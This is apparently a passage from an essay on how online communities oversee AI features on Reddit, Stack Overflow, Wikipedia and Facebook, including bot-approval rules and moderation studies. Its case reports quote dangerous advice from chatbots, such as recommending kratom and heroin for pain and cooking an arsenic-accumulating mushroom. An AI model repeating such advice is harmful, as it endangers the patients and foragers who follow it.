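Professionals can also be impressed by an answer's manner. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health co-wrote a 2024 study of AI answers to questions from Reddit recovery forums. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* reports that clinicians often rated the answers as warm and high-quality, yet some were potentially deadly. Curtis told the magazine that some endorsed detoxing at home when the person needed medical supervision. Alcohol withdrawal, for example, can cause fatal seizures. A reviewer who gives only one overall quality score can therefore approve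 a kind, clear and thorough answer that contains lethal advice. Asking separately whether anything in the answer could seriously hurt someone would make that advice harder to miss.

### How often moderators disagree

A community's judgment also depends on which moderator reviews a case. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, with 4.3 million approvals and removals. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same comment. By this measure, 13.5% of cases were disputed.

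In many of these disputes, a person corrected a decision made by software. A bot acted first and a human acted last in 87% of disputed sequences. In one case, Automoderator removed a harmless remark about body fat because the writer had used the word "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms, and a human then restored it.

It is less clear how often humans disagreed with each other. Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of disputed cases involved only human moderators, but that figure and the 87% cannot both describe the same set of cases. Disputes among humans made up between 1% and 7% of the total, depending on which figure is right.

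Even the higher figure may underestimate disagreement. A dispute appears in the logs only if a second moderator steps in, and many decisions are probably never reviewed by anyone else. To find the true rate, researchers would need several moderators to judge the same comments without seeing each other's decisions.

When one human moderator reversed another's action, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced peers. It could equally reflect rank, since a newer moderator may hesitate to overrule a senior one. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct one, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

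The researchers also asked six language models to decide a sample of the cases. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where humans had disagreed. The paper suggests that better models alone may not solve the problem.

That conclusion goes too far, because none of the six models was among the strongest of its time, and they saw only the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. A human moderator could also read the rest of the conversation and the commenter's earlier posts. Llama 70B did poorly even on the undisputed cases, so the missing context may have mattered more than the difficulty of the disputes.

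These disagreements were also mostly about conduct. The subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial. Disputes were especially common over trolling and brigading (when members of one subreddit go to another as a group to disrupt it), because a moderator has to guess what someone intended. Two pharmacists would probably agree more often about stopping beta blockers than two moderators would about whether a joke was sincere. But some medical questions are also unclear, such as when to send someone with a mild symptom to a hospital.

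### When AI is better than the experts

AI now outperforms many experts, which is a serious objection to relying on even a community of experts who agree. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of clinicians working through a case together. It decides what to ask about the patient's history, which findings matter and which tests to order, and it revises its theories as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

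MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked alone, the study included no specialist teams, and the cases were simulated, so the results do not show whether patients would do better.

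The lack of specialists in the study matters a great deal for a hospital, which would send its hardest cases to specialists. It matters less for a Reddit forum, whose moderators are not a team of specialists. A volunteer reading posts on a phone after work would probably do no better than the physicians in the study.

AI answers also compare well on questions people ask in forums. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues that compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from r/AskDocs. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Evaluators can prefer an answer without finding it more accurate, though, and AI answers tend to be longer. In the study of questions about medicines, the typical chatbot answer had 186 words and the typical physician's answer had 77.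 Still, the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found occasional inaccuracies in AI answers but generally no major harmful errors.

OpenAI's HealthBench paper (2025) tested something closer to oversight. Researchers collected 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for scoring the replies. The researchers then asked physicians to write the best replies they could, sometimes starting from answers by OpenAI's models. The physicians improved on answers from the September 2024 models, but they could not raise the score when they started from answers by the April 2025 models. AI models have advanced considerably since then.

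A reviewer can make a good AI's answers less accurate. Suppose a physician who is right 47% of the time oversees a system that is right 80% of the time, as in Microsoft's emergency cases. If the physician overrules the system whenever they disagree, the final answer is always the physician's, and accuracy drops to 47%. The physician can help only by choosing carefully when to overrule the system.

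### What a less accurate reviewer can still add

One reply is that rare but dangerous errors matter more than average accuracy. A reviewer who knows less than the AI overall may still catch some of its worst mistakes, provided the reviewer doesn't have the same blind spots.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers in a medical forum and 20 of them are dangerous. A volunteer removes 12 of the dangerous answers but also 49 (5%) of the safe ones, so about four out of five removals are mistakes. The review is still worthwhile if a dangerous answer does more than about four times as much harm as losing a safe one. That is surely true of advice that could cause a heart attack, but the same reviewer would do more harm than good with advice on formatting a spreadsheet.

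There is good evidence that chatbots have given dangerous answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. HealthBench also scored models on the worst of several answers to the same question, and even the best models did much worse on this measure than on average. But the chatbots in the Draelos study are now about two years old. The study also didn't measure what share of unsafe answers forum volunteers would notice, and the case for community review depends heavily on that share.

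Another reply is that the AI on a website may be much weaker than the AI that makes headlines. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) tested several models on everyday health questions from people at a university. ChatGPT-4o answered 85% of them accurately, while Llama3-8b, a small model that is cheap to run, answered 50%. In Microsoft's study too, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

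A company that answers millions of free searches has a financial reason to choose a cheap model. Its product may also answer immediately, whereas MAI-DxO asks questions first. If the woman with angina searches for "stop beta blocker feeling fine", she may never mention the angina. Reddit Answers gave dangerous advice on pain relief in 2025. But cheap models keep improving, so this argument will weaken over time. It is also mainly a reason to have oversight, and doesn't show that volunteers can provide it.

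A third reply is that communities have relevant knowledge beyond medical facts, such as how their members use advice. A recovery forum may forbid all advice on doses, even correct advice, because its moderators have seen newcomers misapply it. Knowing more pharmacology than anyone in the forum would not give an AI the right to overturn that decision.

The evidence that local context matters is fairly good. About 40% of GPT-4's answers in the opioid-recovery study did not fit what the person needed. Some people who were distressed and wanted comfort got a list of facts, and someone who asked how to recover without medication got a list of medications. Alipour and colleagues found that Llama 70B's chance of agreeing with a moderator on a disputed case ranged from about 46% to 60% across typical subreddits. However, stronger models can follow written rules, and communities could write down more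 of what they now leave unsaid. Knowing the local context also doesn't give a community authority on factual questions. If most members of a forum believed that it was safe to stop beta blockers suddenly, they would be wrong.

Finally, checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The pharmacist can reject the beta-blocker answer without being able to diagnose chest pain, as long as she knows that patients should not stop the drug abruptly.

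HealthBench offers some evidence that people can check answers they could not have written better themselves. Its physicians could not improve on the newest models' answers, yet physicians had written the criteria used to find faults in those answers. For example, a criterion might require a reply about stopping a beta blocker to warn against stopping suddenly. A volunteer who could not write a better answer could still apply that test in seconds. But criteria catch only the errors that someone anticipated, and some fields have much better tests than others.

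### Code, citations and medical advice

Code is the easiest of the three to check. If an AI answer on Stack Overflow is supposed to sort a list of dates, a reader can run the code and see within a minute whether it does. The reader does not need to understand why it works, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Programmers also find out quickly when they have misjudged an answer, which should make them better at judging the next one.

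Some serious faults don't show up when the code is run. A program might build a database query by inserting whatever a visitor enters in a form. It will return the right records in every ordinary test, but an attacker could enter a command that exposes the whole database. To spot this, a reviewer has to read the code and know what to look for.

Checking a citation takes longer. An editor has to find the source, which may be behind a paywall, and read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. The check is worthwhile because AI text often cites real sources that do not contain the information, as Wiki Education's staff found. Two editors who read the same page will usually agree on whether a statement is in it. They may disagree on whether it is the best source, and neither will notice a better one that the AI left out.

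Personal medical advice is the hardest to check because the forum rarely learns what happened. A woman who stops her beta blocker after following a bad answer may feel fine for a few days and thank everyone. If she then has a heart attack, she is unlikely to come back and report it. The answer keeps its votes, and the moderator who approved it never learns of the mistake. Even after ten years, a moderator could have very little idea of how often they were right.

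| Field | Cheapest useful check | What the check can miss | When people discover a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Run the code | Security holes and unusual inputs | Often within minutes |
| Encyclopedia articles | Read the cited source | Omissions and better sources | When another editor looks up the source |
| Personal medical advice | Compare the advice with official guidance | Details of the patient's case that nobody posted | Possibly never |

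A medical forum can check AI answers more easily if its members can compare them with a published source. The pharmacist could reply with a link to the drug's official leaflet, which warns against stopping it suddenly, and any moderator could see that the AI answer contradicts the leaflet. This works for well-known dangers that apply to nearly everyone who takes a drug, but not when the right advice depends on a patient's kidney function, their other medicines or a symptom they forgot to mention.

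Checks that take little effort are also the easiest to automate. An AI system can run code before it posts an answer, and it can compare a claim with the source it cites. Volunteers would then add least in programming, where they can judge most reliably. Medicine needs human judgment more, but volunteers there have the least opportunity to learn whether their judgments are right. A medical community could more reliably check AI answers for a short list of known dangers, such as sudden withdrawal, unsafe doses and missing advice to seek emergency care, than certify that the answers are correct.

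## Who controls the AI features that platforms run themselves

A medical community that can recognise a short list of dangerous answers still needs some power over the system that produces them. When that system is the host company's AI feature, the company decides how much power the community has.

### Six powers, from weak to strong

Suppose the beta-blocker answer comes from such a feature. The pharmacist and her fellow moderators might be able to do any of the following:

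1. Report the error. They tell the company that the answer is dangerous, and its staff decide whether to do anything.
2. Attach a correction. The answer stays up, but patients see the pharmacist's warning beside it.
3. Exclude a topic. The feature stops answering questions about coming off prescribed medicines.
4. Opt out. They switch the feature off on their forum's pages, whatever the subject.
5. Approve the feature before launch. It doesn't appear in the forum until the community has agreed to it.
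6. Stop the feature across the site. Patients no longer meet it in any forum or in the main search.

The order is rough. Excluding a topic from the whole site could protect more patients than switching the feature off in one forum.

The host organisation holds most of the stronger powers on all three platforms:

| Power | Reddit's AI search | Stack Overflow's AI Assist | Wikipedia's AI summaries (paused) |
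|---|---|---|---|
| Report an error | Anyone can complain in public, but in October 2025 moderators had no way to flag an answer | Anyone, on the site's discussion pages | Anyone, on Wikipedia's discussion pages |
| Attach a correction | Moderators can only post a general warning in their own forum | The company has announced no such power for the community | The Foundation has promised editors a part in moderating summaries |
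| Exclude a topic | Reddit | The company | Not settled |
| Opt out | Reddit, whose 2026 changelogs list no switch for moderators | The company, which had no plans for a switch in late 2025 | Not settled, but the Foundation overrode a community on another feature in 2014 |
| Approve before launch | Reddit | The company, though it asked moderators before an earlier trial | The Foundation, which has promised to involve editors |
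| Stop across the site | Reddit | The company | The Foundation, which paused its test after editors objected |

### Reddit Answers and pain relief

In October 2025, someone reading a thread on r/FamilyMedicine in Reddit's mobile app noticed that the app was suggesting "Related Answers" from Reddit Answers. One, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", recommended kratom, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Kratom is a herbal extract that is illegal in some US states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns against using it because of the risk of liver damage, seizures and addiction.

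A healthcare worker tested Reddit Answers and posted the results, which Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quoted. For chronic pain, the first source it cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. The worker then asked about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services, but another led to a post whose author claimed that heroin had saved their life and controlled their pain. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that advice on fever in newborn babies mixed accurate steps with potentially dangerous ones. News reports disagree on whether the person who first raised the alarm was a moderator or an ordinary user.

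The AI was repeating a claim about heroin that a Reddit user had written. Reddit Answers builds its replies from posts and comments across the site and links each part of a reply to its source, according to Make Tech Easier's *Reddit Just Got Smarter*. A claim that the moderators of r/FamilyMedicine would have removed at once can therefore reach their readers from a forum with looser rules. The links let a moderator trace bad advice to the original post, but the moderator cannot remove that post if it is in another community.

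The moderators could not remove the AI's answer either, because Reddit's software, not a member, had put the Related Answers on the page. They had no setting to turn the feature off and no way to flag a dangerous answer, as moderators of several other health forums confirmed. The healthcare worker worried that readers would assume r/FamilyMedicine endorsed the advice. The worker asked Reddit to filter health questions better, and to disable the feature in medical and mental health forums or let their moderators opt out.

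Reddit responded within days but did not provide an opt-out. An employee told moderators that the company had changed where Answers appears. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Related Answers on "sensitive topics" would no longer appear on conversation pages. Reddit Answers already excluded some mature topics, along with material from communities that were private, adult, or quarantined (restricted by Reddit because of their content). Engadget asked which topics now counted as sensitive but had received no reply when it published.

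On the scale of powers, this was a topic exclusion that the company controlled. It addressed the worry about endorsement, because the advice no longer appeared under a doctors' discussion. But Reddit described changing only where the answers appeared and did not mention correcting them, so someone who typed the same question into the search box might still have received the advice on kratom. Moderators also gained no say over the list of topics, so if Reddit's staff had not thought to include beta blockers, the pharmacist could only complain again.

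The only tool the moderators of r/FamilyMedicine had left was a notice at the top of the forum. In it, they told members that they "do NOT and CANNOT endorse Reddit Answers" and asked them to disregard everything it produced. This is a weak correction because people who find an answer through search never see the notice, and because the notice covers every answer, including the one that linked to crisis services.

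### What Reddit has changed since

Reddit's AI search has since spread to more of the site. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) collects the changelogs in which the company lists new features for members and moderators. In March 2026 Reddit began testing product recommendations in AI search. By September it was also highlighting product names, including those of health and beauty products, in some members' conversations. Readers who tap a name get an AI summary of what people on Reddit think of the product. The company also planned an "Ask" tab that would put AI answers next to ordinary search results.

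None of the changelogs from March to November 2026 lists a switch for moderators to turn off AI search or its answers in their communities, though they do list switches for other features. When Reddit introduced video comments in June, moderators had a week to choose their settings before ordinary members could use the feature. Another change lets moderators allow or forbid images, videos and links separately. Reddit also began showing small communities in the feeds of larger related ones. It included every community by default, but moderators can opt out, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Several moderators complained that it should have been opt-in. Horne reported that even Rules Hub, which uses AI to enforce a community's rules, is optional.

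Reddit can therefore build settings that let each community turn a feature on or off, and it often does. It may treat AI search differently because that feature serves people searching the whole site. Reddit also has a financial reason, since it began testing advertisements in its search results in November 2026. If a medical forum opted out of AI answers, people might search less, which would cost Reddit much more than a forum opting out of video comments.

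Reddit has promised to consult moderators on at least one change. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the company would work directly with them before changing Old Reddit, an older version of the website that many moderators still use. Reddit did not offer them a veto, and the promise did not cover AI search.

### Wikipedia's AI summaries

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week test of "Simple Article Summaries" on Wikipedia's mobile site. AI-generated summaries in plainer language would appear above the text that editors had written. The idea came from a discussion at the Foundation's 2024 conference, where some editors thought summaries could help readers with dense, technical articles. Those editors also wanted clear labels and an easy way to report mistakes.

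Particle.news' *Wikipedia Halts AI-Generated Summaries After Editors Warn of Credibility Harm* reports that the Foundation chose Aya, a model from Cohere, and marked each summary with a yellow "unverified" badge. Readers would see the summaries only if they opted in. The test was more cautious than Reddit Answers, which had appeared under medical discussions without anyone asking for it.

Editors nevertheless overwhelmingly opposed the AI-generated summaries. One, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, begged the Wikimedia Foundation "not to test this, on mobile or anywhere else", and predicted immediate and irreversible harm to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. The same editor called Wikipedia a byword for "sober boringness" and wanted it to stay that way. Others feared that unchecked summaries would introduce errors and bias.

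The Foundation paused the plan on June 11. Particle.news reported that the trial had begun nine days earlier, but the Foundation wrote of pausing "the launch", so the test may never have reached readers. The Foundation acknowledged that it had not consulted editors well enough. It said that it had no plans to bring summaries to Wikipedia without editors' involvement, and that any such feature would require a way for editors to moderate it.

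That promise is stronger than anything Reddit offered its medical moderators, but it doesn't specify how much control editors would have. "Involvement" could mean a binding vote or a comment page. A moderation process might let editors correct each summary before anyone reads it, or only report bad ones afterwards. The promise could also leave volunteers with a lot of checking. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so at five minutes per summary, checking one for every article would take more than 580,000 hours.

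The editors got the test paused without showing that the summaries were bad. A short, labelled, opt-in test could have measured how often Aya made mistakes and whether readers learned more, and the pause delayed that evidence. But the editors had reason to object before the test began, because once a feature has users and a team that maintains it, an organisation has more to lose by withdrawing it. The Foundation had been much less accommodating eleven years earlier, when volunteers objected to a feature that was already running.

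### Superprotect

That feature was Media Viewer, which opened a picture in a large window over the article when a reader clicked on it. The dispute tested who could switch off software on Wikipedia, though the feature didn't involve AI.

English Wikipedia's editors held a request for comment on Media Viewer in 2014. The editor who closed the discussion on July 9 found a "clear consensus" for disabling the feature for readers with and without accounts, and two days later added the words "by default". *Echoes of the past haunt new conflict over tech initiative* (The ed17, 2014) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation's staff quickly refused. Editors had reached a similar result the year before on VisualEditor, a new editing tool.

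In a poll that ended on August 8, German Wikipedia's volunteers voted to turn Media Viewer off by default, with 72.5% in favor. German administrators could do this themselves by editing a page of code that runs in the browser of everyone who reads the site. Thoma's *MediaViewer and Superprotect* reports that administrators and a Foundation employee repeatedly changed the page on August 9 and 10, switching the feature off and on again, and that the Foundation then applied a new level of protection, called "superprotect", which prevented administrators from editing the page.

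The German administrators had more technical power than any Reddit moderator has over Reddit Answers, but they held it for about two days. They could change the code only because the Foundation's software allowed it, and the Foundation could remove that ability.

An angry reaction from volunteers on several of its sites led the Foundation to withdraw superprotect by the end of August, but they did not win a right to opt out. The Foundation's executive director, Lila Tretikov, maintained that it must be able to make "an ultimate determination" on changes that affect all users, once it has heard from the community (announcement quoted in Tony1 (2014), *Media Viewer*).

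### AI Assist on a site that bans AI answers

Stack Overflow doesn't allow members to post AI-generated answers, but it now provides its own to readers. On June 25, 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) announced a limited experiment with an AI search tool. Its earlier tools had only retrieved answers from the site, but this one was a general chatbot that showed related Stack Overflow posts in a sidebar. On December 2, the company released a revised version to everyone as AI Assist, which it called the "new entry point" to the site.

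Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025) describes how the released version works. The tool first searches Stack Overflow and the other Stack Exchange sites for relevant posts, then summarises the best ones and credits the people who wrote them. A language model then checks the summary against the question and adds material of its own if something seems to be missing. If the search finds nothing useful, the model answers the question by itself. By launch, more than 285,000 people had used the tool.

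The next day, a user asked the company's staff on the site's discussion pages how AI Assist fitted with the ban on AI answers. The site's help page gives three main reasons for the ban: readers expect a human to have written and checked the answers, anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere, and AI tools cannot cite their sources to the site's standards. The user argued that AI Assist had partly solved the citation problem but had not addressed the other two.

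Other users replied that the rules were consistent because the ban covers what people post, and AI Assist does not post anything. One compared the ban to keeping AI text separate from human text rather than keeping it off the site. Another thought the tool simply gave people a new way to find human answers. The person who had asked was not satisfied and pointed out that the question was for the staff.

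The defenders are right about the rule. They also have a practical point, because AI Assist's replies don't become part of the permanent collection of answers and so don't add to the unchecked answers that led moderators to ban ChatGPT.

But the same separation keeps AI replies away from the people who could check them. When a member posts faulty code, others can vote it down, comment on it or fix it, but an AI Assist reply goes to the person who asked, and no one else can vote on it. The company suggests that people who want to verify an AI reply ask the community. Volunteers may then correct the tool's answers one question at a time, with no power to change how it answers the next person.

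Moderators cannot turn off Stack Overflow's AI Assist. A staff member wrote that the company had no plans to provide switches for any part of it. The community's authority over AI posts never extended to the company's products. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), even the sites' freedom to set their own rules on AI posts came from a company decision, and the moderators consulted the company before adopting the first ban.

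### A trial that asked moderators first

The same company had recently been more cautious in its Answer Assistant experiment, in which an AI model drafted answers to questions on a few Stack Exchange sites. Stack Overflow (2025) wrote that the experiment would at first run only on sites whose moderators had agreed to take part. The company hoped to reduce unanswered questions and turn some passive readers into editors. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported that the drafts stayed hidden until the community had "verified, edited and curated" them.

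This gave the sites two of the stronger powers. Their moderators could refuse the experiment, and where it ran, members could correct a draft or leave it hidden. If a medical site worked this way, the pharmacist would see the beta-blocker answer before the patient did. She could add the warning about stopping suddenly, and if nobody had time to check the draft, the patient would get no AI answer. With AI Assist or Reddit Answers, readers get the answer without anyone checking it first.

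Even this trial was not entirely open. In December 2024, before the public announcement, users noticed an "Answer Bot" and asked what it was doing. A moderator posting as Mad Scientist replied, in *Timeline for What is "Answer Bot" and what is it doing?* (2024), that the company had told moderators across the network about the idea and had received "lots of feedback". But those moderators had not known about this particular test or which sites had agreed to it. A few moderators had given permission on behalf of sites whose members had to work out for themselves what was happening.

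The trial also asked volunteers to make the AI's answers usable. That may suit a small site with many unanswered questions and a few keen experts, but it would be much harder on a site where questions arrive faster than anyone can check drafts. A tool that answers everyone instantly is also easier to sell than one that waits for volunteers.

### A chatbot in a mushroom-foraging group

A late 2024 case on Facebook shows why it matters whether a community can refuse a feature before it starts or only remove it later. A chatbot called FungiFriend appeared in the Northeast Mushroom Identification & Discussion group, which had about 13,000 members, many of them beginners. A member asked how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, a mushroom that accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one death. According to Gizmodo, the chatbot called it "edible but rare" and suggested cooking methods including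 soups and stews. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* reported that it also suggested sautéing it in butter.

Neowin's *Meta's chatbot is straight up telling mushroom hunters to cook up poison* says that Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the chatbot automatically and that the group's administrators were rushing to remove it. If so, they could remove an AI feature, which Reddit's medical moderators could not do, but only after it had started giving advice. The question seems to have been a test, so probably nobody was about to eat the mushroom, but a beginner who had picked some might have asked the same thing.

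Experienced foragers in the group could have warned Meta beforehand that a cooking tip is dangerous if the mushroom is poisonous, and asked it to exclude the subject. When a feature is on until a community opts out, it is in effect tested on the first few readers. A feature that can give deadly advice should stay off unless the community switches it on.

### Whether communities should be able to opt out

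An opt-out is practical because it takes moderators almost no work. They make one decision instead of checking AI answers that can appear at any hour and that they may never see. Opt-outs also give the company feedback that is hard to dismiss. If most medical forums switched off Reddit Answers and most gaming forums kept it, Reddit would have a good idea of where to improve it.

However, switching off an AI also removes its safe answers. In the earlier example of an AI that gives 1,000 answers in a medical forum, 20 of them dangerous, it would prevent all 20 but also remove the other 980. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than 49 times as much harm as a safe one does good. It may well be worthwhile for advice that could cause a heart attack, particularly if patients can still ask the forum's human members, but it probably isn't for a forum about houseplants.

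Excluding a topic can be much more efficient than switching the whole feature off. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers are about stopping or changing a medicine, and that 15 of the 20 dangerous answers are among them. Excluding that topic prevents 15 dangerous answers and also removes 85 safe ones, fewer than six for each dangerous answer prevented. The pharmacist knows which topics are likely to produce dangerous answers, which Reddit's staff may not know. So moderators could do more good by controlling the list of excluded topics than by having a single switch, although they would need the switch if the company ignored their list.

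Companies have reasons to refuse both. Opt-outs make a service uneven, because a reader might find an AI answer in one forum and none in the next, without knowing why. This objection is weak on Reddit, where communities already differ in whether they allow images, videos, jokes or AI-written posts, and Reddit built many of the settings that control this. A sensible policy would also produce uneven service if the AI is good at some subjects and dangerous in others.

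A more serious difficulty is that one AI answer may draw on many communities at once. If each answer used posts from five communities, and one community in ten had withdrawn its posts, about 41% of answers would lose at least one source, assuming that communities decided independently. The answers could also get worse, because doctors' forums would have the strongest reasons to withdraw, and an AI without their posts might rely more on posts from people who recommend kratom.

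That is an argument against letting communities withdraw their posts, but r/FamilyMedicine's critics wanted the AI's answers off the forum's own pages. Reddit could grant that without removing any sources from its search, and it did so itself for topics it considered sensitive. However, such an opt-out doesn't help a patient who uses the main search, where the same answer would still appear. To protect that patient, Reddit would have to exclude the topic across the site or correct the answer.

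The companies' best argument is that moderators do not represent readers. Far more people read a forum than run it, and many readers may like a feature that the volunteers detest. Media Viewer may have been an example. Thoma mentions a survey in which 60% of users liked it, although critics thought the survey was biased. In the German poll, 72.5% of voters wanted it off by default.

A feature's popularity with readers is a good reason to overrule moderators on convenience, but a poor reason to overrule a pharmacist on a drug's dangers. Readers are the best judges of whether pictures should open in a large window, because that is a matter of taste, but the safety of stopping a beta blocker is not. The woman with angina may be very pleased with an AI answer that tells her what she hoped to hear, but she asked because she did not know, so she is poorly placed to judge whether the answer is safe.

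When a dispute is about convenience, a company can accommodate both the moderators and the readers. English Wikipedia's editors wanted Media Viewer off "by default", and any reader with an account could still have turned it on. A medical forum could likewise turn AI answers off by default and let readers turn them on, except on a short list of subjects where the AI would give no advice to anyone.

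## Approving bots and agents before they run

English Wikipedia's editors review bots before they run, whereas companies usually launch an AI feature first and hear from the community afterwards. A bot is a program that edits without a person deciding on each change. Its operator must describe its task and get permission from volunteers before it edits any article. The same rule applies to AI agents, although editors wrote it for much simpler programs.

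### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's bot policy treats bots more strictly than people because bots can edit much faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. Even at the usual speed limit of 20 edits a minute, a bot can make 1,200 edits in an hour.

On Wikipedia, a bot's operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste computing resources, and does a task that other editors agree should be done. The bot needs its own account, normally with "bot" in the name, and the account's page must identify the operator's main account. Operators remain responsible for everything their bots do. They must repair any damage and answer questions promptly and politely on Wikipedia, where anyone can read the exchange.

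To get permission, the operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast. Any editor can comment on the request. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of community-approved volunteers with programming experience, decides on it. A member usually allows a short trial first, with the bot running slowly enough for people to check its edits. The group then approves the task, declines it or extends the trial. It can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks. Closed requests stay in a public archive, so anyone can later compare what a bot is doing with what its operator promised.

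Approval covers only the task in the request, and a completely new task usually needs separate approval. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or does something outside its approved task. Editors can also ask for an approved bot to be reviewed again, and the group may then withdraw its approval. One editor, Headbomb, compares approval to a driving licence, because people who drive without one get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to hit anyone.

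The trial matters partly because fewer people look at a bot's edits afterwards. Once the group approves a bot, its account normally gets a "bot" flag, and Wikipedia's lists of recent changes hide its edits by default.

Bots that run unsupervised generally may not make changes that depend on context. Writing a paragraph about a drug depends on context far more than correcting spelling does, but the rule excludes even spelling correction, because an apparent mistake may be someone's surname or part of a quotation. Editors make exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will not make such errors, or if the community has agreed to tolerate some, as it has for ClueBot NG, which undoes vandalism.

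The policy also exempts formal work by the developers of MediaWiki, the software Wikipedia runs on. The approvals group therefore has power over volunteers' bots but probably would have had none over the Wikimedia Foundation's AI summaries.

### The bot that signed other people's comments

A dispute in 2006 showed that a bot can pass the approval process and still anger the people it affects. Editors are supposed to sign their comments on discussion pages by typing four tildes, which the software turns into their username and the time. Many forgot, and other editors sometimes added the missing signatures by hand. A user called Hagerman wrote a bot to add them automatically.

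*The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes Hagerman's request to run HagermanBot on Wikipedia, filed on December 1. Tawker, a member of the approvals group, asked for a proof of concept and for details of how the bot gathered its data. Hagerman supplied both, and Tawker approved the bot about 24 hours later, with nobody else taking part. HagermanBot started work just after midnight on December 3 and signed 790 comments on its first day. By the end of the month it was one of the most active accounts on the site.

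Some people hated the bot. An editor called Sensemaker preferred to sign by typing "-Sensemaker" by hand, but the bot did not recognise this as a signature and kept adding another. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exempt Sensemaker, then changed course when another editor argued that readers needed to see when each comment was made. Sensemaker asked the approvals group to require a way to opt out.

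The bot's supporters pointed out that a guideline already asked everyone to sign. Its critics answered that a person who occasionally adds a missing signature is very different from a program that does it to everyone at once. The critics had a good point, because editors had agreed on the guideline when only people enforced it, inconsistently and often days late, and had never decided whether they wanted perfect enforcement.

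Another editor, Rich Farmbrough, thought the supporters had read the guideline correctly but suggested letting people opt out, to avoid turning editors against bots in general. Hagerman agreed the next day. Farmbrough then created a tag called "nobots" that works for other bots too. An editor can put it on a page to keep bots away, or adjust it to allow only certain ones. One operator published the code that a bot needs to recognise the tag, and other programmers shortened it to four lines. Geiger reports that the approvals group began refusing some requests from operators who would not provide an opt-out.

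The tag stops a bot from editing a page only if the bot's operator has programmed it to check for the tag and obey it. The system works because volunteers can refuse permission to an uncooperative operator and block a bot that ignores the community's wishes.

HagermanBot's request involved only two people, and neither spoke for editors who disliked automatic signatures. The current policy warns that agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often caused controversy later. It encourages operators to notify the parts of Wikipedia that a bot would affect before the group decides.

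### Operators who won't listen, and bots that write articles

Approving a program doesn't guarantee that its operator will behave well. BetacommandBot tagged images that lacked a proper justification for using copyrighted material. Many editors accepted that the work was necessary, but they objected to the bot's mistakes and to how its operator, known as Betacommand, handled complaints. Between 2007 and 2012, the conflict went three times to the Arbitration Committee, which settles Wikipedia's most difficult disputes. The third case ended with Betacommand banned for at least a year. The approvals group could not have imposed that ban because it has no authority over operators' conduct.

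Other disputes were about how much a bot should be allowed to write. In October 2002 a bot called rambot added more than 30,000 short articles on American towns and counties, filling in a standard text with census figures. Some editors welcomed the coverage, while others thought the articles were lifeless and swamped everything else. The argument helped produce Wikipedia's first rules for bots.

The Wikipedia in Volapük, a language that a German priest invented in the 19th century, grew even more abruptly. In 2007 one of its few editors used a bot to create most of its more than 100,000 articles, hoping to attract new speakers. Editors from other Wikipedias proposed closing the site or deleting the bot's articles, but the proposals failed.

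Lsjbot, a bot run by a Swedish editor, had written a million short articles in several languages by 2013, many of them about plant and animal species. It also wrote most of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a Philippine language. That Wikipedia has millions of articles but very few active editors.

These bots copied facts from databases into fixed sentences, so they could not invent a town's population as a language model might. They could still repeat a database error thousands of times. Volunteers could never read all the articles the bots produced, and the smaller sites had hardly any volunteers. Prior approval is also a weak check when the bot's operator makes up a large part of the community that would have to approve it. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a stricter global approval process for small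 Wikipedias that do not have their own.

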